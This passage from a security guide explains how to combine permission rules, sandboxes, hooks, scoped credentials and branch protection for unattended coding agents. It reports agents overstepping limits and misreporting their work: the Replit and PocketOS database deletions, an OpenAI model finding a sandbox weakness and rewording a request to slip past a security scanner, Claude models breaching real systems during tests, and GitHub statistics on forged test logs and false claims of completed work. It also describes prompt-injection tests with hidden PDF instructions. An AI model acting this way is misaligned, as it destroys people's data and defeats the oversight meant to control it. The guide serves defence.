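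Permitting fewer and narrower hosts reduces this risk. An ask rule for `git push` adds a check on the usual way to upload code, but not on uploads by other programs. Organisations with stricter needs can replace Claude Code's proxy with one that decrypts traffic and refuses particular requests, much like the gate in Dhuri's boundary tests. No such filter keeps project files from the model's provider, because the agent has to send the provider what it reads to work.

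Credentials cause the most serious problem, because an agent can use them to cause damage outside the machine. Suppose the agent has a cloud password that lets it delete databases, and the sandbox permits connections to the cloud provider. If the agent deletes a database, the deletion happens on the provider's computers, which the developer's kernel doesn't control, so the company can lose its data even when the sandbox works correctly.

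Claude Code can hide a credential from commands by giving them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to chosen hosts. Commands can then use the service without holding the credential, which makes it harder to steal. Requests sent through the proxy still have all the credential's permissions, so if it allows deleting a database, a command can still delete it.

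Narrower credentials address this. A password that only grants read access to one test database can't be used to delete the live one, whatever the agent does and wherever the command runs. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the developer's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues more limited credentials inside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* assumes that code written by an agent can use any credential in its environment, and recommends separate environments for work that must not share data.

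A narrow credential can still permit a harmful action if the task requires that access. For example, an agent that publishes packages needs a token that can publish, and the same token can publish a faulty release. An ask rule can require a person to approve the release, a hook can check that the tests have passed, and the package server can require a separate approval.

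## What do the accidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

In two of the best documented accidents with coding agents, the agents deleted production databases, which hold a company's live data. One happened at a customer of the programming platform Replit in July 2025, and the other at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had acted on outside systems during internal tests. In all four cases, someone had told the agent about limits or given it information that should have prevented the incident.

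Most of the evidence comes from people who lost data or from companies whose products were involved, and both have reasons to stress the other side's mistakes. The agents' explanations, which the press quoted widely, are even weaker evidence. If a developer asks a model why it deleted a database, the model will produce a plausible answer that may not describe what led to the command.

### A freeze stated in words

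Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. He had told it to freeze the code, meaning to make no further changes. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also reports an instruction not to change code without permission. These limits were all advisory, and on 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database.

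Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data, and of claiming that recovery was impossible. That last claim was probably false. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, reports that Replit recovered the data, but Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* says Lemkin lost weeks of work. After an accident like this, a developer should check the provider's documentation instead of relying on the agent to know what can be restored.

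Replit's chief executive responded to the deletion, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). Geeks Around Globe lists separating databases among the fixes that followed. If this means the agent works on a development copy, it addresses the cause better than a stricter freeze would, because the agent would have no access to live data.

### A token in an unrelated file

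In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted his company's production database on 24 April 2026. Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds.

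Crane writes that both the project and Cursor's built-in instructions had explicit safety rules. He quotes them only from the agent's answer when he asked it for an explanation. One rule in that answer forbids destructive Git commands unless the user requests them, and another forbids guessing. Written prohibitions can have the same gaps as deny lists. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so the first rule didn't literally cover it, though most developers would expect an agent to ask first.

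The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the accident was closer to a mistake than to a deliberate override, but the agent's answer doesn't prove it. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the main events. Railway's website let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. They disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access and that PocketOS had created this one only to manage web domains. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

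A narrower token might not have saved the database. The ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but he doesn't describe a way to limit them to certain operations. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains in production, a token limited to production could presumably still have deleted the volume there.

When Crane wrote his post, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions requested by programs. That change doesn't depend on predicting what an agent will do, and it would have made this disruption much shorter.

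### A sandbox that did not hold

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed them and opened a public pull request (a proposed code change).

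A sandbox, which is an enforced control, was supposed to block outside access. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in it, whereas earlier models had given up on the submission. The model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, though nobody had planted text to mislead it.

The harm was small but irreversible. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

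In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an access token, so the model changed the attempt to get past the scanner. It stated this purpose in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so someone reading the whole session could have noticed the attempt that the scanner missed. Permission rules and most hooks have a similar limit because they check one tool call at a time.

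OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it runs. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. OpenAI gives no figures, but the finding is consistent with the decline in compliance that McMillan saw over a session.

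To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI doesn't report how many. OpenAI rated all the actions they missed as low in severity. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to access other machines, but it logged in to some of the same user's and tried unsuccessfully to access other employees'. A company with customer data on such machines might consider that serious.

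The test also reused situations from the incidents that had led OpenAI to build the safeguards, so it provides little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, which is encouraging, but that period was only several weeks.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

On 21 July 2026, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a different test environment and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of those runs, which made up three separate incidents.

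Unlike in ordinary programming, the models' task in these tests was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could search.

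In four runs, the model gained access to a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, the model compromised another company's application.

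The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. These failures show the importance of testing a sandbox's isolation before relying on it. They reveal little about how strong a correctly configured sandbox is, because the models used a connection that people thought was closed.

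Anthropic writes that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks telling the models which systems were in scope would probably have helped. The tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's released models. Anthropic believes these would have blocked the attacks, but does not report testing this.

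The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already compromised the application. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents with different tasks, so it is too early to rely on newer models to stop themselves.

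### Which controls would have helped?

Nobody has repeated these accidents with different controls in place, so the answers in the table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Control | Replit | PocketOS | OpenAI's GitHub post | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer written instructions | Doubtful, because the freeze was already explicit | Possibly | Possibly, because the instructions conflicted | Probably, in Anthropic's view |
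| A person's approval of the final action | Yes, if they read the request | Yes, if they read the request | Possibly, but someone would have to be available during a long run | Impractical across so many runs |
| Working network limits | Doubtful, because the database was on the same platform as the agent | Yes, unless they permitted connections to Railway | Yes, but the limits in place had a flaw | Yes, but the connection was open |
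| No powerful credentials within reach | Yes | Yes | Probably, because posting to GitHub requires an account | Doubtful, because the models gained access during the tests |
| A way to undo the action | Apparently limited the damage | Would have shortened the disruption | No, because others had already copied the method | No |

Limiting the agent's access to live data would have protected the two databases most dependably. Clearer instructions might have helped in some cases, but the Replit freeze shows that even a clear instruction can fail. Common permission rules would also have missed some of these actions. For example, a deny rule for `rm` wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent deleted the volume through a request to Railway's servers.

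In hindsight, it is easier to name a control that would have stopped a particular accident than to know how much that control would hinder everyday work. If PocketOS had blocked all connections to Railway, its agent couldn't have deleted the volume, but it also couldn't have managed the staging environment there.

### 547 failures reported on GitHub

Famous cases may be unusual, so it helps to compare them with a larger collection. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) gathered 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub repositories of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Dhuri cites this collection of incidents. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. Three people reviewed those and confirmed 547 as harm or risk from ordinary use, excluding setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational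 consequences.

The table shows the seven most common kinds of failure, leaving out overconfident claims that unsafe or untested work was sound. Those claims appeared in 50 reports. One report can fall under several headings.

| Kind of failure | Reports | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
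| Bypassed access limits or required approval | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the project's state or earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as test logs | 53 | 9.7% |
| Exposed secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents (59.6%) as high or critical in severity. The incidents caused data loss in 170 cases, a security breach in 101 and financial loss in 48.

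Some of the reports closely resemble the famous cases. One user told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. Another agent, asked to debug an authorisation error, searched the developer's machine for credentials and used some it found, which exposed them in an outside service's logs. Like the agent at PocketOS, it treated a credential it happened to find as one it was allowed to use.

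Outdated instruction files can also contribute to failures. In one report, an agent relied on an eight-day-old CLAUDE.md instead of checking the current code, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a feature that already existed. Experiments suggest that this problem is not rare. Dhuri, Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

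The reports are less useful for explaining why agents fail. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 incidents to the agent giving an instruction too little weight, but public reports rarely include the internal records needed to confirm this. When they looked more closely at 15 incidents, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. The category for bypassed limits combines agents that got past an access control with agents that ran commands without asking, so its count of 100 reports doesn't measure how often permission rules fail.

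More than 65% of the reports involved fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk rises with an agent's power to change things. That is plausible, but developers may also use agents more often for these tasks. The severity ratings are somewhat better evidence. Failures were rated high or critical in 65.1% of the bug-fixing reports and 68.4% of the setup reports, compared with less than half of those on documentation and optimisation. However, people may be more likely to report a setup failure if it did serious damage.

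The study appeared in May 2026, before auto mode became the default in Claude Code. Agents that now run with a classifier may therefore produce a different mix of failures.

### Blocked actions rarely make the news

The 547 confirmed failures make up 3.3% of the issues that the researchers collected, but this isn't the rate at which agents fail, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Nobody counted the dangerous actions that a control prevented, either. When a deny rule blocks a deletion, the agent receives a refusal and continues working, so the developer has little reason to report it. In Dhuri's boundary tests, the gate blocked 11 forbidden requests across five runs, which in a real project would probably have ended up in a log that few people read.

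This makes it hard to compare controls by counting accidents. Suppose a sandbox stops 9,990 of 10,000 harmful commands and an instruction file prevents 10 of 20. Both leave ten accidents to report, although the sandbox stopped 99.9% of the harmful commands and the instruction file only half.

Instruction files are far more common than hooks, so accidents will often involve a broken written instruction even if such instructions usually work. The 40.4% in the GitHub reports shows that agents break explicit instructions, but not that instructions fail more often than other controls.

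Public reports also miss harm that nobody notices. In one of the GitHub cases, an agent set up an unnecessarily expensive cloud database, and the developer noticed only six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived. The organisations in Anthropic's incidents might never have learned about the intrusions without Anthropic's review. Accidents could therefore be more common than public reports suggest, even though the news makes each agent session look riskier than it is.

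Anthropic's review is unusual because it reports how many runs it covered. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But that rate doesn't apply to coding agents, because the models had instructions to attack and lacked their usual safeguards. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the runs had an open connection.

A team can learn from a single accident without knowing how common such accidents are. PocketOS didn't know that a token it had stored for managing domains could delete its production database. Other teams can search their projects for stored tokens and check what each one can delete.

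## How can the controls be combined for unattended work?

Suppose a team wants a coding agent to upgrade the dependencies of a JavaScript payment service overnight. Nobody will answer a prompt before morning. npm downloads the packages from a public registry, so each new version is outside code, and it may run as soon as npm installs it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* identifies unattended runs as a case where isolation matters most.

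The team sets six limits. The agent may edit only the project and contact only the package registry. It must never read production credentials, push to the main branch or commit secrets, and it must leave the tests passing.

### A control for each limit

No single control covers all six limits, so the team assigns each one separately.

| Limit | What the instruction file explains | Control during the run | Control outside the agent |
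|---|---|---|---|
| Edit only the project | Where changes belong | Permission rules for the file tools, sandbox for commands | A machine that holds only a copy of the project |
| Never read production credentials | Tests use fake credentials | Read deny rules, which also apply to sandboxed commands | No production credentials on that machine |
| Never push to main | A script pushes the finished work | Deny rule for `git push`, no connection to the code host | Branch protection |
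| Contact only the registry | Skip packages that need another host | Sandbox network limits, deny rules for the web tools | A firewall |
| Commit no secrets | Stage first, then commit separately | Hook that scans before a commit | Secret scanning before and during the push |
| Leave the tests passing | Run the tests after each upgrade | Deny rule for edits to the tests | A separate server that runs the tests again |

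The instruction file has a different job from the other controls. An agent that doesn't know about a limit may spend half the night trying to get around a refusal, so the file gives it something permitted to do instead:

```markdown
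## Overnight dependency upgrades
- Upgrade one package at a time. Run `npm test` after each.
- If an upgrade needs a change to a test, undo the upgrade.
- Tests use the fake credentials in `.env.test`. Use no others.
- Commands can reach only registry.npmjs.org.
- Stage files first, then commit in a separate command.
- Don't push. A script checks and pushes the branch later.
- If a command is refused, don't look for another route.
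  Note the package and the reason in UPGRADES.md and go on.
```

### Permission rules and sandbox settings

The team starts the run in don't-ask mode, so Claude Code denies any call that would need approval. The rules list what the job requires:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Edit(./**)",
      "Bash(npm outdated)",
      "Bash(npm install *)",
      "Bash(npm test)",
      "Bash(git add *)",
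      "Bash(git commit *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Read(./.env.production)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Edit(./tests/**)",
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "WebFetch",
      "WebSearch"
    ]
  }
}
```

In this mode, an unlisted `git push` would fail even without the deny rule, but the rule is useful because it still applies if a colleague later runs the job in another mode. The team uses Read deny rules for the credentials instead of the sandbox's `denyRead` setting. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, users can't lift a deny rule in managed settings but can widen the sandbox's read limits.

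The same file contains the sandbox settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false,
    "filesystem": { "allowWrite": ["~/.npm"] },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
      "strictAllowlist": true
    }
  }
}
```

By default, `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` lets nearly every sandboxed command run without approval, so the short allow list would have little effect. Setting it to false sends each command through the permission check first. The `allowWrite` line lets npm use its cache, which is outside the project.

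The team keeps this file outside the repository and passes it at startup:

```bash
claude -p "Upgrade the dependencies as CLAUDE.md describes." \
  --permission-mode dontAsk \
  --settings /opt/overnight/settings.json
```

Claude Code would ignore `strictAllowlist` in the project's own settings. According to Anthropic, when someone turns off unsandboxed retries through `--settings` or managed settings, Claude Code also ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox. Passing the file this way therefore prevents a merged change to the project from exempting a command from the next night's limits.

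Environment variables need separate treatment because the shell that starts the job may contain a production key. The team should start the run from an account whose environment has no production keys. Anthropic also offers `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, which removes credentials from the environment of every program Claude Code starts, including hooks and tool servers that run outside the sandbox.

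### A hook that scans commits

The permission rules allow `git commit` but can't check what a commit contains, so the team adds a hook:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "if": "Bash(git commit *)",
        "command": "/opt/overnight/scan-commit.sh",
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The script searches the staged changes for two recognisable kinds of secret, live keys from the payment company Stripe and private encryption keys:

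```bash
#!/bin/bash
refuse() { echo "Blocked: $1" >&2; exit 2; }

STAGED=$(git diff --cached) || refuse "could not read the changes"
[ -n "$STAGED" ] || refuse "stage the files in a separate command"

grep -qE 'sk_live_|PRIVATE KEY' <<< "$STAGED"
[ $? -eq 1 ] || refuse "possible secret, or the scan failed"
exit 0
```

`grep` returns 1 only when it has searched the text and found no match. The script refuses on any other result, including an error in `grep` itself.

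This hook runs before the whole shell command, so if one command both stages and commits a file, that file isn't in the staged changes when the hook checks them. The script refuses when nothing is staged, but it can miss a file that the agent adds to changes it staged earlier. Soldani made a similar mistake in the first version of his handbook, which told readers to inspect the staged changes before staging anything. The inspection showed nothing, and the commit that followed went unreviewed. A real secret scanner would recognise many more kinds of key, but it would miss the same files if it ran at the same moment.

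The agent should run the tests itself, inside the sandbox, and another machine should repeat them. `Stop` hooks are commonly used to run tests at the end of each turn, but that would be a mistake for this job because hooks run outside the sandbox with the account's full access. The hook would give newly upgraded packages the access that the sandbox is meant to deny.

### Checks outside the agent

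When the agent finishes, a script running under a different account scans every commit on the new branch for secrets, because a key that one commit adds and the next removes is still in the history. If the scan finds nothing, the script pushes the branch and opens a pull request for a person to review in the morning.

Only this script holds a token for the code host, and the token should expire soon after the push so that it is useless if stolen later. The agent never has the token, so it can't misuse it, whatever it reads or decides. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a further check in Claude Code on the web, where a component outside the agent confirms that a push goes only to the configured branch before attaching the token.

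The server that hosts the code should also reject direct pushes to the main branch, however they are made. The script's account shouldn't be an administrator of the repository, because administrators may be able to remove this protection. Many hosts can also reject incoming commits that contain known kinds of secrets.

The server should run the tests with a command that the agent can't change. An upgrade has to edit `package.json`, which also defines what `npm test` does. Without editing any test files, the agent could change that definition so that fewer tests run, either by mistake or to finish the task. The reviewer should therefore check any change to the scripts in that file.

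Network limits are hardest to apply to the whole agent, because Claude Code has to reach the model. If the team runs the entire process in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, Anthropic requires `api.anthropic.com` to stay reachable. Two other hosts handle sign-in, but a run that uses an API key doesn't need them.

### Testing the setup in a disposable copy

Before the first real run, the team should try each forbidden action in a throwaway copy of the project. The copy needs fake credentials and a test repository with a protected main branch, and it should contain nothing the team would mind losing.

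An ordinary attempt tests only the first control that blocks it. If the deny rule stops a push, the network limit and the branch protection behind it remain untested. The team can test the sandbox separately by temporarily allowing a small probe script that tries several forbidden actions. It can test the server's branch protection by pushing to the test repository from an ordinary terminal.

| Attempt | First control to block it | How to test the next control |
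|---|---|---|
| Create a file in the home directory | Permission check | Probe script gets a file-system error |
| Read a fake production key | Read deny rule | Probe script can't open the file |
| Push to main | Deny rule | Probe script has no connection, then the server rejects a push from the terminal |
| Contact an unlisted host | Deny rule for the web tool | Probe script gets a 403 response from the sandbox's proxy |
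| Commit a fake secret | Hook, with its own message | Later scan finds the secret on the branch |
| Finish with a failing test | Nothing during the run | Server refuses to merge the change |

For each attempt, the team records whether something blocked it, which control did so, and the exact error. If the model declines to try, the attempt doesn't test the controls, and the team must test them another way, for example by running the hook script directly. The team should also test permitted work, such as upgrading one package, because a setup that blocks everything would pass all six tests.

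Claude Code can produce much of this record itself. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* describes an output format that lists each event in a run. The list normally begins with the model, tools, tool servers and loaded plugins, so a script can stop the job if any of these are unexpected.

The tests need repeating after every update, and updates are frequent. Soldani checked his handbook against version 2.1.241 on 23 August 2026 and against 2.1.322 on 12 November, so the version number rose by 81 in 81 days. Some updates change what a setting protects. Before version 2.1.285, for example, a project could turn unsandboxed retries back on after a developer had turned them off in their own settings. In May 2026, Anthropic planned to make `--bare` the default for scripted runs, which would stop Claude Code from finding the payment service's CLAUDE.md on its own. The agent would then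 start its overnight run without those instructions.

Since nobody will repeat these tests by hand every day, the team can pin the version the job uses, update it perhaps once a fortnight, and have a script run the tests before each new version does any real work.

### When two controls share a fault

A second control helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 forbidden pushes, and a deny rule and a hook each miss 50. If the misses are independent, the hook misses about 5% of the 50 that got past the rule, so two or three pushes get past both.

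Now suppose that 40 of each control's 50 misses have the same cause, such as a project script that pushes even though the command that starts it doesn't mention Git. Those 40 pushes get past both controls, and the other misses rarely coincide. The hook has therefore cut the number that get through from 50 to about 40, whereas an independent control would have cut it to two or three. If the team adds branch protection that also misses 5%, but for unrelated reasons, only about two pushes get through.

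These numbers are invented, but the overnight setup has several possible shared faults. A hook's `if` filter uses the same pattern syntax as a permission rule, so copying a pattern from one to the other can copy its gap. Claude Code runs both checks, so a bug in one release could affect both. The sandbox takes its limit on `~/.aws` from the Read deny rule, so a misspelt path in that rule would leave the credentials open to both the file tools and commands. Even if the team writes the two limits separately, it can get one wrong by assuming that paths work the same way in both. In the sandbox's file settings, unlike in permission rules, `/secrets` means a folder at the top of the file system.

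Keeping production credentials off the machine and turning on branch protection don't depend on any of these controls. A team with only an hour for the whole setup should do both before writing a second hook.

### An evaluation of combined controls

Most evidence on these controls covers them one at a time. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested several together on Claude Code, Codex and Pi to find out whether an organisation could package existing security products with an agent and give them to every developer. For Pi, Gore built a version called SHarD that installs the agent and its controls with one command.

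Gore tried four controls. A commercial content filter was supposed to keep malicious text away from the model. A scanning service checked skills before installation. A tool restriction blocked file deletion through the shell. A third-party sandbox called nono limited access to files and the network. He dropped the content filter before building SHarD.

He wrote 23 tests, based on a list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP. The tests included a PDF with hidden instructions, a malicious skill, a request to delete a file, and a request to contact a host that wasn't on the permitted list. All the agents started with every action allowed. A pass scored one point, a failure scored zero, and a mixed result, such as when an agent read an attack but didn't act on it, scored half a point.

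| Tests | Claude Code, before → after | Codex, before → after | Pi → SHarD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content (9) | 66.7% → 66.7% | 61.1% → 61.1% | 37.5% → 44.4% |
| Skills (6) | 58.3% → 100% | 16.7% → 75.0% | 58.3% → 100% |
| Tool restriction (2) | 50.0% → 100% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 50.0% → 100% |
| Sandbox (6) | 58.3% → 100% | 50.0% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 100% |
| All | 60.9% → 87.0% | 45.7% → 69.6% | 52.3% → 78.3% |

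The sandbox result is the most relevant to the payment service, because the tests check limits the team also needs. With the sandbox on, Claude Code and SHarD could work in the permitted folder and reach the permitted site, but not the forbidden ones.

The other gains are less impressive than they look. Only two tests covered the tool restriction, and one of them checked that a permitted action still worked, so the rise from 50% to 100% comes from a single blocked deletion.

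The scoring also favoured the skill scanner. In five of the six skill tests, an agent could earn full marks only if the scanner ran. An agent that read a malicious skill, recognised it and refused to install it earned half a point. Without a scanner, an agent that handled all six skills sensibly would score 58.3%. Claude Code and Pi scored exactly that, so they had apparently already refused all the malicious skills. For them, the scanner only stopped the malicious text from reaching the model. That has some value, but the table makes it look as if the scanner caught skills that they had missed.

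Gore describes the tests as basic checks of whether a control works at all, so a score of 100% doesn't mean an attacker would fail. One person designed and scored the tests, and the results can vary between runs. SHarD once came across its own skill scanner, became more cautious, and then recognised the hidden instructions in the PDF before opening it. It didn't recognise them beforehand again in similar tests.

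The failed attempts to combine controls are at least as useful as the scores. The content filter responded in only one of its nine tests, and it flagged the skill scanner as an attack and stopped it from working. Gore had to switch the filter off for all the other tests. nono's network filter conflicted with Codex's own proxy, so he couldn't limit network access on Codex at all. Testing each product alone would not have revealed either conflict.

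A write limit should also protect more than the obvious locations near the project, as one accident shows. Gore asked the unprotected Pi to connect to a malicious tool server. Pi doesn't support such connections, so it searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that kept Pi inside its project would have prevented this.

### What the setup costs

Refusals will stop some useful work. A payment service's tests probably need a database, and on Linux a sandboxed command can't directly reach a database running outside the sandbox on the same machine. The team could exempt the test command from the sandbox, but then the upgraded packages would run with full access. It is safer to spend the night running only the tests that don't need a database and leave the rest to the server, although some upgrades that pass overnight will then fail in the morning.

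Other refusals are harder to predict. A package may download part of itself from a host that the team didn't list. When Gore first limited Claude Code's network access, the tool couldn't reach the model until he also permitted a monitoring company's hosts. A skipped upgrade can be a security risk if the new version fixes a flaw in the payment service, so someone has to read `UPGRADES.md` each morning and deal with the urgent cases by hand.

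Checks also take time. The skill tests took 18 to 30 seconds without controls, but between 1 minute 49 seconds and 8 minutes 13 seconds with the scanner. This delay hardly matters overnight, but it would annoy a waiting developer.

The least visible risk is that people will trust rules that don't work. The first version of Soldani's handbook included a file that was supposed to keep `.env` out of Git. Each line ended with a comment, which Git treated as part of the file name, so the file protected nothing. Readers who copied it had reason to feel safer than readers without such a file, but they weren't. Running `git check-ignore -v .env` would have shown the mistake in a second, and Soldani now runs that check on every such file in the book.

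### A supervised session

If a developer does the same upgrade during the day, the setup can be looser because somebody can answer questions. The team can use auto mode, let sandboxed commands run without prompts, and remove `strictAllowlist` so a package that needs another host doesn't have to wait until the next day. They can also replace the deny rule for pushes with an ask rule.

The developer can also let the agent retry commands outside the sandbox, which solves the database problem. Anthropic documents an ask rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)` that requires a person to approve each retry, even in auto mode or bypass mode, and even if an allow rule matches the command.

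Branch protection should stay on, and the agent should still have no access to production credentials. These controls take almost no effort from the developer and don't depend on anyone reading prompts carefully.

### An agent that reads untrusted material

The overnight agent already reads some text from strangers, such as release notes in the packages it installs. Letting it read public bug reports as well would increase the risk, because anyone could then write to it directly. A separate job with fewer permissions should handle those reports.

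An agent that only sorts and summarises reports needs no shell, no web access and no credentials except those for the model. Claude Code's `--restricted` option comes close to this. According to Soldani, it removes the built-in tools that run commands or fetch web pages unless the person starting the session names them. It also confines the file tools to the working directories and ignores the user's and project's settings. Anthropic designed it for automated testing on shared machines, but the same limits suit this job. The team should still run it in a disposable container or virtual machine that holds only the reports.

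The summary can pass an attack on to the overnight agent. If a report falsely claims that a certain package fixes the bug, the summary may repeat the claim, and the agent may then install that package from the permitted registry. No rule in the overnight setup would stop it, because the job's purpose is to run `npm install`. A person should therefore read the summary before it reaches an agent that can change the payment service, and should approve any package that is new to the project before the agent installs it.
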